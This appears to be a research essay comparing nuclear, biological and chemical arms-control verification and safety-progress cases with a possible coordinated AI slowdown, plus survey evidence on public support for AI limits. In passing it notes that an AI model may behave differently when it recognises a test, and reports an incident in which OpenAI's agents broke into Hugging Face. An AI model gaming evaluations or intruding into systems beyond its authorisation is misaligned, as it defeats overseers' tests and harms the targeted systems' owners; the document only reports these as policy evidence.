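Arguments about muffled nuclear tests continue. On 30 September 2026 the US government set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to allegations that China has been secretly conducting muffled tests. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (Rombach and Wirth) treats the allegation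 as unconfirmed.

### Satellites and the first limits on missiles

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that satellites made the agreement possible, because each side could now count the other's launchers without permission.

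This is the best example of better verification technology leading to an agreement. But satellites removed only one of the Soviet Union's reasons to refuse a freeze. In 1964 a freeze would also have locked in its numerical disadvantage, and by 1972 its build-up had removed that objection because it had largely caught up.

The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could detect silos and submarines but could not count the missiles themselves. Both countries could still put more warheads on each missile, and they did. A limit on computing power has a similar weakness if developers can get more capability from the same chips.

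Doubts about verification were not always sincere in this period. Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted on its own territory, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

### A sensor at the factory gate

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban land-based intermediate-range missiles, which satellites could easily miss because they are small and travel on trucks. The United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to accept intrusive inspections, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would be able to visit America's most secret factories. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

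A narrower method solved much of the problem. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's closed container. Inspectors could learn from it whether a banned missile was leaving the factory, but very little else.

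Verification techniques and political will had developed together by the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. The US government began looking for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, and in 1986 Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of spying, partly to hide how badly organised the army was.

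Verification worked for decades but could not keep the treaty in force when relations worsened. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile, and it later withdrew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists several other agreements that the parties abandoned or suspended, including New START, under which Russia stopped sharing information in 2023.

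### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system. The United States had given up its own biological weapons three years earlier, so it had little to lose by signing. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Most countries appear to have followed the ban, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, the most dangerous violator.

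Inspections would have been technically hard, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes biological weapons. Secrecy also mattered. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman draw on, the US government still opposed routine inspections in the 1990s, after the Soviet programme had come to light, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

| Agreement | Technique and political will | Were technical doubts sincere? |
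|---|---|---|
| Ban on tests in the air, space and sea (1963) | Technique first | Doubts mattered little |
| Full test ban (1996, not in force) | Some will first; technique by the late 1960s; enough will only in the 1990s | Yes, but opponents also used them |
| 150-kiloton limit (1974, ratified 1990) | Will first, then joint measurements | Partly; analysts could misread the geology |
| SALT I (1972) | Satellites first, though the military balance also changed | Often, but some inspection proposals were for show |
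| INF Treaty (1987) | Both together | Mixed; both sides had real secrets to protect |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Will without technique | Partly; governments also wanted secrecy |

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both gain from an agreement that keeps the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a country can let inspectors in, and inspectors with enough access could detect almost any violation.

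An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to allow enough inspection to assure one side without making the other too vulnerable, and often no level of inspection achieves both.

Their model shows how much inspection an agreement needs. In each period, a state that cheats spends *k* and has probability *λ* of gaining a new weapon, which is worth *G* more to it than the agreement's collapse would be. If the attempt fails, the other side still detects it with probability *τ*. The agreement saves the two sides *S* in total, and at most all of that can go to the side tempted to cheat. If we ignore the discount for delay, an agreement is possible if [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* is at least *λG* − *k*.

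For example, if *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.2 and *S* is 4, an agreement is possible when the chance of detection is at least 11%. Suppose safety research makes an arms race less harmful, so that each side would get 1 more without an agreement, while a successful cheat would do no better than before. *S* then falls to 2 and *G* to 9, and the minimum chance of detection rises to 28%. An agreement therefore needs more intrusive inspection when racing is safer, as in Gan's model.

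Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in other periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but did not limit armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but he kept inspectors out of his palaces because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors learned. American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt.

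The theory doesn't explain everything. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments also use arms control to gain an advantage, and that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts politics first, because designing checks is of no use if neither side wants an agreement. That view explains the slow progress towards a full test ban better than the trade-off does, because by the late 1960s each side could monitor much of the other's testing from outside.

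The trade-off looks severe for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into everything else a country does. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The problem may be worse for evidence about alignment than for chip counts, because an evaluator who wants to know why a model behaves well may need to see how the company trained it.

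Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that ease the trade-off: inspectors from a trusted third party, better remote sensing, and more open societies. Alignment researchers could contribute most to the first. The INF sensor is a good model for their work, because it showed inspectors the one thing the treaty required them to check and revealed almost nothing else.

### Baker's lessons for AI

Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He studied three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on existing weapons, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did fail.

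The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is his main example. Its early inspectors concentrated on facilities that countries had declared and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After the 1991 Gulf War, governments learned that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones under inspection. They then gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

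For AI, Baker recommends that researchers develop affordable ways to check how developers use their chips without exposing secrets. He also recommends that governments start with a limited inspection system that they can strengthen quickly once there is political will. The nuclear agency could adopt some improvements by majority vote, while others needed each country to ratify them, which took years longer.

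He thinks these preparations would make verifying rules on large-scale AI training no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed. Countries have accepted comparable intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and inspectors under New START counted warheads through soft covers that hid their design.

Few countries have seriously tried to cheat the strongest nuclear verification systems, so a clean record is weak evidence that those systems would catch a determined cheat. Nuclear inspectors can also be slow. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still checking for undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted its wider powers. Similar delays could matter in an AI slowdown, because in Gan's main example an agreement fails once a cheat can catch up in less than about seven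 months.

Later writers have raised other objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares Baker's argument with more sceptical ones and notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that interpretability research cannot yet provide an equivalent. Baker and colleagues have since proposed six layers of checks, which no longer rely on hardware alone.

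His advice to start small is probably the most useful part for a slowdown. Seismologists made their greatest improvements after the 1963 treaty, while monitoring real underground tests. A modest AI agreement could likewise give evaluators access, money and practice they would not get while waiting for a complete one.

### Where the comparison fails

Inspectors who watch a missile being destroyed know it is gone, but they can't be sure that deleting a trained AI model eliminates it, because someone can copy the file before they arrive. If a company releases a model publicly, no government can recall it. An AI agreement therefore has to control what developers build more than what they keep, and inspectors have less chance to correct a mistake.

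Cold War governments owned their missiles and could open a base to inspectors if they chose, but the leading AI models belong to private companies that hide their methods from one another and from foreign governments. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that commercial competition would keep AI advancing even if the world's militaries agreed to stop. Civilian nuclear power is a partial precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states offered to open their own commercial plants to inspectors too.

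AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Seismologists needed about ten years to learn to identify underground nuclear tests reliably, and the physics stayed the same throughout. AI evaluators may have only months before a new generation of models makes their tests less reliable. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas monitoring an explosion does not change how the rock responds.

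Governments could improve verification without giving anyone much more reason to race, because better seismographs did not make bombs safer to build or more useful. Many alignment methods do make AI systems more useful. Even Vela had a small version of this problem. Its plans included nuclear explosions for seismic research, and the Soviet Union objected that the United States could use them to develop weapons. The Defense Department did plan to study weapons effects in the same explosions. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, and the United States postponed the explosions indefinitely.

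## Past cases in which a technology became safer during a dispute over restraint

Better seismographs made nuclear tests easier to detect but no less harmful. In four other disputes, scientists or companies said they had made the contested technology safer or had found a way to manage without it. They offered hydrogen bombs with little fallout, weakened laboratory bacteria, replacements for chemicals that destroy ozone, and ways to maintain nuclear warheads without exploding any. Support for limits fell in some of these cases and grew in others, so safety progress does not always erode restraint.

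### A clean hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets its energy partly from fission, which splits heavy atoms, and partly from fusion, which joins light ones. Fission produces most of the fallout, so designers called a bomb "clean" if nearly all its energy came from fusion. Fallout was the main reason the public wanted nuclear tests to stop, so clean bombs could have removed much of the case for a ban.

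The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced in May of that year that its progress so far suggested large bombs need not spread dangerous fallout over wide areas. On 24 June the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller told President Eisenhower the same thing. The meeting lasted 40 minutes, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who had also heard the physicists, remained sceptical and urged him not to reverse his position on a test ban.

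On 3 July a reporter asked President Eisenhower whether he had become less enthusiastic about an agreement. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that his offer still stood, because the political and psychological benefits of stopping tests would justify some scientific disadvantage. He still insisted on adequate inspection and a later end to making bombs. The United States had always set such conditions, he said, so Lawrence and Teller had not changed his formal position.

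But they had given Eisenhower a new reason to keep testing. *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1957) records that on 9 August he approved Hardtack, a large series of tests planned for 1958. Relying on Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, Eisenhower told reporters that 40% of the forthcoming tests were mainly for developing clean weapons. A 1958 assessment in the State Department records lists low-yield clean weapons among the designs that scientists could not finish if testing stopped, so a ban would have ended work on the improvement that was meant to make testing acceptable.

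The physicists' claims were partly true. Designers could cut fallout sharply, but only in very heavy bombs. Herbert York, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The clean designs for Hardtack weighed six tons or more, far too much for the missiles the military was planning. Even a bomb with no fission would release neutrons that made the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. Livermore was also developing a light warhead for submarine missiles that got most of its energy from fission and would produce much more fallout.

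Eisenhower wondered whether to share the clean design with the Soviet Union, and told reporters that the scientists wanted other countries to have it. But Teller had asked an aide after the June meeting to tell the president that sharing it was a bad idea. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wasn't interested. The White House's *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) quotes him calling it "a stupid thing" to discuss clean atomic weapons.

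By the autumn, Eisenhower's own advisers were attacking the decision to keep testing. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), the physicist Isidor Rabi told him in October that accepting Teller's and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake. Rabi worried more about Soviet progress than about fallout. He believed that Soviet warheads had a weakness that further tests would reveal to their designers, and he wanted the government to study an immediate halt. Eisenhower answered that stopping now would be a "complete, sudden reversal" and hard to explain to the public and to allies. Although Eisenhower said he wanted restraint, months of defending tests had made it more awkward for him.

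The clean bomb could also have served as an argument for stopping. In March 1958 officials drafted an announcement of a two-year halt in testing after the Hardtack test series. The draft is attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*. It praised the coming series for contributing to weapons with much less fallout, which would have let Eisenhower present the halt as the end of a successful programme. He never issued it. Instead, he invited United Nations observers to watch a large explosion with drastically reduced fallout (Eisenhower, 1958, *The President's News Conference*). The demonstration device weighed ten tons without shielding. The government later cancelled the event.

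At the end of March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own tests. According to the National Security Archive, this put Washington under great political pressure. In July Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to prevent a complete halt. In a message in the State Department records, they proposed an annual limit on the fission fallout that each country's tests could spread, which would have let the weapons laboratories go on testing as long as they kept the fallout down. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1958), issued on 22 August, Eisenhower welcomed the conclusion of experts in Geneva that it was technically possible to supervise a ban. He offered to negotiate one, and American tests stopped that autumn.

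The promise of a clean bomb delayed American restraint by at most 14 months, and probably by less, because Eisenhower had attached conditions to a ban before he met the physicists. Lawrence, one of those physicists, went to Geneva as a delegate and surprised his colleagues by accepting the idea of a ban.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) covers some of the later history. In October 1961 the Soviet Union set off a 58-megaton bomb with a lead jacket instead of a uranium one, which reduced fission to about 3% of its energy. That made the bomb very clean by Teller's measure, but the fission alone still released more than 100 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1962 Teller still held out the possibility of a fission-free weapon.

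Testing underground reduced fallout far more. Eisenhower had come to favour leaving underground tests out of a treaty, partly because of growing evidence that fallout was harming people's health, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The 1963 treaty left them out, and public pressure for a full ban faded while testing continued for decades. This is the stronger evidence that making a technology safer can weaken restraint, because this time the improvement was real and most of the public stopped worrying.

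### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give bacteria DNA from animal viruses. The signers wanted the pause to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the new organisms from spreading.

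About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, urged them to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Such bacteria will die even if somebody spills a flask, whereas sealed rooms and safety cabinets protect people only if the staff follow the rules. The participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous should wait.

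Some participants expected to have suitable bacteria within weeks, but Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, needed more than a year to make a strain that met the standard. His bacteria could not build their cell walls without a chemical that the human gut does not supply, and bile killed them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued rules in 1976 requiring certified bacteria of this kind for many of the riskier experiments.

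The prospect of containment probably did more to shape the pause than to start it. Nobody had built the weakened bacteria when Berg and his colleagues wrote their letter. They were worried about the hazards, and they gave up little by pausing, because few laboratories could do the experiments and no company was yet selling products made this way. But researchers could see from the letter's terms that they were not giving up the work for good. Containment mattered more at Asilomar. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted the pause to end. Biologists who agreed with him could accept strict rules because the rules let them resume work, while more cautious colleagues could insist that the riskier experiments wait for the weakened bacteria.

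The arrangement came under strain once researchers were competing to be first. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to copy the rat insulin gene before anyone else and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

Curtiss's bacteria were as weak as he had intended, but the ordinary laboratory strain turned out to be fairly safe already. When volunteers swallowed it, it disappeared from their guts within days, and experts who met in 1977 concluded that researchers could not accidentally turn it into an epidemic disease. Curtiss had wanted a broader pause in 1974, but he wrote to the NIH in 1977 that he now saw no danger in such work with these bacteria. The NIH began to relax its rules the following year.

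Safety progress did end restraint in this case, and the biologists seem to have been right to resume, as far as accidents are concerned. Containment allowed them to restart before they knew how small the danger was, and what they learned afterwards justified looser rules. But the people judging the risk also wanted to do the research, and the organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons off the agenda. Weakened bacteria don't protect against a government that wants dangerous ones, and the secret Soviet weapons programme later used genetic engineering.

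### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. It also began looking for substitutes.

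CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because cheap alternatives already existed, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont found promising substitutes for refrigeration, but they would have cost several times as much to make, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were legal. In the early 1980s the threat of further regulation receded, and the company largely abandoned the search.

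DuPont changed its position in two steps. The first came in September 1986, when it followed an industry group in supporting an international limit on CFCs. The company said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation gave companies a reason to develop them. A year later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

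DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the scientific evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere as well as Antarctica. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The new evidence of harm best explains the timing, since chemists did not invent any decisive substitute in those 20 days. The substitutes help explain why DuPont could act on that evidence so fast. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. An international limit would also bind its foreign competitors and create a market for the replacements, which nobody would otherwise buy. DuPont's earlier promise had not made it stop when the evidence was weaker and the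 alternatives were further from ready.

Once governments had agreed on cuts, companies could invest in alternatives with more confidence, and as alternatives appeared, governments could demand stricter limits. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996. Some users saved money. Electronics companies, for example, found they could clean many circuit boards with cheaper solvents, or solder them in a way that needed no cleaning.

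The claim that the substitutes were safe was true for ozone, at least compared with CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. It was less true for the climate. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce them as well.

### Keeping warheads reliable without explosions

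The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in September 1992, and Congress wrote the halt into law soon afterwards. Weapons designers worried that warheads would deteriorate with age, and that without tests they might not notice. The government responded with a program called stockpile stewardship. Each year, engineers take apart some warheads of each type and look for damage. Scientists study how the materials age, run experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, and use supercomputers to simulate what those experiments can't reproduce. They check the simulations against records from more than 1,000 past tests.

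The programme made it less risky for a country that relied on its warheads to give up nuclear tests, though it did not make the tests themselves safer. This helped President Clinton in 1995, when officials disagreed about whether a test ban should still allow very small explosions. In August that year JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, concluded that the United States could keep high confidence in its existing warheads without tests, and that very small tests would add little. About a week later Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small.

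Clinton attached conditions to his support for the nuclear test ban in case the scientists were wrong. The laboratories would receive long-term funding for stewardship, and officials would report every year on whether the warheads were still safe and reliable. If officials could no longer vouch for a warhead type essential to deterrence, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty. Stewardship soon cost about $4.5 billion a year. Critics saw the money partly as the price of the laboratories' support for the ban.

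The Senate considered the treaty in October 1999. A few days before the vote, the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified that stewardship was making progress, but they could not guarantee it would succeed. Some of its most important tools were years from completion, including a giant laser at Livermore that was well over budget. Richard Lugar, a Republican who usually supported arms control, was among those who thought it was too early to rely on the programme. Opponents also doubted that monitors could detect very small tests. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

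Party politics probably mattered at least as much as the technical doubts. Only four Republicans voted in favour, and no Democrat voted against. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but the Republican leadership went ahead after less than two weeks of hearings and debate. The parties would probably not have divided so neatly if the state of the programme had decided the vote, though its immaturity did give senators a respectable reason to vote no.

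So far, the programme's supporters have largely been right. The United States went more than three decades after 1992 without an explosive test, and the laboratories continued to vouch for the warheads. In 2006 JASON reported that the plutonium cores of most types should last at least 100 years, much longer than designers had assumed. But nobody could have shown this to the Senate in 1999. Clinton could act on a promising programme because he would get a new report every year, while the senators had to vote on a treaty with no end date.

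Stewardship reassured the United States, but it made the treaty look less fair to India, which lacked such advanced laboratories. India complained in 1996 that the nuclear powers could go on refining their weapons in laboratories while other countries gave up tests, and it refused to sign. The treaty cannot enter into force without India.

### Making an activity safer or making it easier to give up

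The table compares the four cases.

| Case | What became safer | Who said so | Was it true? | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bomb | Exploding a hydrogen bomb | Lawrence, Teller and Strauss | Partly, and only for heavy bombs | Gave Eisenhower a reason to keep testing for about a year |
| Recombinant DNA | Doing the experiments | Brenner, Curtiss and others | Yes for accidents, not for weapons | Helped end the pause, with strict rules at first |
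| Ozone substitutes | Doing without CFCs | DuPont and other companies | Yes for ozone, less so for the climate | Made deeper cuts acceptable |
| Stockpile stewardship | Doing without nuclear tests | JASON and the weapons laboratories | Largely, but not yet proven in 1999 | Helped persuade Clinton but not the Senate |

Cleaner bombs and weakened bacteria made a restricted activity less dangerous, which gave people a reason to continue or resume it. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and stockpile stewardship made the restricted activity easier to give up, and supporters of limits could use them to win over the companies and officials with the most to lose. This difference fits Gan's model, in which an agreement lasts longer if cooperating becomes more rewarding but racing does not.

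Four hand-picked cases can't show how often either effect occurs. All four are well known partly because safety claims played a large role in them, and all depended heavily on decisions in the United States. Disputes in which nobody noticed a safety improvement, or in which an improvement made no difference, might look quite different.

A coordinated AI slowdown would also have substitutes for the more capable models it delayed. Companies could earn more from the models they already have, hospitals and laboratories could use specialised systems instead of more capable general ones, and researchers could use existing models to answer questions that would otherwise require new ones. Alignment researchers could help with all of this by making today's models more reliable. A method for safely training a much more capable model is more like Curtiss's bacteria, because its main use is to let developers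 proceed.

The two kinds of progress are unusually hard to separate in AI. A refrigerator company that switched to a substitute had no further use for CFCs, but an AI company that learns to make its current model trustworthy can often apply the same method to the next one. It can also use profits from the current model to pay for training the next. DuPont supported a limit on CFCs once it expected to make money under it. AI companies would reason the same way only if they expected good profits from models below the limit and believed that their rivals could not go above it.

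## Surveys and experiments on whether safety news reduces support for limits

Voters can make it easier or harder for a government to sign an agreement to slow AI. If good news about alignment makes them less willing to accept limits on AI, a slowdown could lose its political support before the danger has passed. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by telling people about success or failure in alignment research and then asking whether they still want a slowdown.

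The closest evidence is mixed. Good news about AI's effect on the environment made Americans less keen to regulate AI. But in several large experiments, learning about geoengineering, a possible technical fix for climate change, did not reduce people's support for cutting emissions.

### Experiments with news about AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is the nearest thing to a direct test. In its experiment, a representative sample of 2,142 Americans saw either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-based technology. So good news about AI can weaken support for regulation. But the participants were rating regulation, not a pause, and people may need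 more convincing to believe that a powerful AI system will stay under control.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of bad news about AI in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present-day harms or benefits, or read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. These changes are small, and Hoes and Gilardi don't report whether they affected support for AI policies.

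*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, reports that people who considered AI a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. But this is a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be quicker to see risks.

People new to the subject seem easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the general public might react differently.

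A direct test would not be hard to design. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine an AI system with feelings. It told some people that safeguards against the system's suffering were in place and others that there were none, then asked whether they supported the project. A similar experiment could report a breakthrough in alignment to one group, a serious failure to another and nothing to a third, then ask everyone whether they support a pause. It would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 64% to 59%. The total would be roughly the number of people Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study.

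### How many people want AI to slow down

In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was moving too fast and only 8% said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The survey had a margin of error of 2.9 points and took place soon after leaders of AI companies had called for a slower pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said AI was moving too fast.

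More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% of adults chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll published in mid-September in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, well below the 64% of adults in Labow's figures from later that month. The gap probably comes from whom the pollsters asked and how, not from a change of opinion within two weeks.

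Support for a slower pace also doesn't necessarily mean support for an international agreement. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 American voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a similar result among 1,741 voters. But when Fox News (2026) asked about working with other countries on AI regulation, voters split 51% to 49%, with 6 in 10 Democrats for coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans for acting alone. Finke notes that opinion data are sparse in most countries outside the United States and Britain. This is a serious gap for anyone planning an agreement with China.

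### Opinion before and after the alarms of 2026

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). When Quinnipiac asked the same question in September, the figure was 53%. Between the two polls, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and several company leaders asked for a slowdown.

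If news that dramatic hardly changed public opinion, good alignment results might not change it much either. But the question was about daily life, so people could have become more worried about a catastrophe without changing their answer.

The March figure was 11 points higher than a year earlier. During much of that year, automated audits were finding less misalignment in new models. Few voters probably followed those audits, so this is a weak test of whether safety news falsely reassures people, but it shows that public worry can grow while measured alignment improves.

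### Support that depends on proof

Many people say they want limits only until some condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The news site Common Dreams reported a September 2026 Data for Progress poll on a bill that would pause advanced AI until guardrails are in place and ban superintelligence altogether.

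| Poll | What people supported | Share | What would meet the condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% | Convincing evidence of safety |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | A stop until the safety of powerful AI can be evaluated | 30% | Trustworthy tests |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | A pause until guardrails exist, with a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds | A regulator with clear rules |

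These conditions require different things from alignment researchers. Better tests would meet Quinnipiac's condition as worded even if they showed that AI was dangerous, although people who chose that option would presumably not want development to resume then. Congress could create the regulator without any progress on alignment.

Conditional support could fall quickly once people believe that safety has been proven. If everyone in the Future of Life Institute's 64% meant the condition literally and would stop supporting a pause once convinced, the majority would disappear after just over a fifth of them were convinced. The political effect would be the same whether the proof was sound or a company had merely presented it well.

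Distrust may weaken the effect of safety news on support for limits. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a company's safety announcement might convince few people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which uses a 2023 US survey, found that people who trust AI companies and AI technology were less inclined to support slowdowns and bans. But the seven-country study found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, so it is unclear how much trust matters. An independent evaluator might be more persuasive than a company.

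Many people also want limits for reasons that alignment would not remove. For example, a perfectly aligned system could still put its users' employees out of work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk had the least. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

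Alignment failures can strengthen a case for limits that begins with everyday concerns. The consultancy Engagious played messages to conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to the Hugging Face attack and finally to future catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how many voters would respond this way. But if the recommendation is right, good alignment news would remove one part of the argument for limits and leave the most popular part intact.

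Good safety news may reduce support for mandatory standards less than it reduces support for a pause. A safety standard remains useful after a model passes it, because the next model has to pass it too. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that they preferred mandatory standards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, although its pollsters paired most options with the strongest objection to them.

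### Does a technical fix weaken support for cutting emissions?

Climate researchers have tested a very similar worry about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. It would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. Many scientists feared that even discussing it would make people less willing to cut emissions. They call this a moral hazard, after the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

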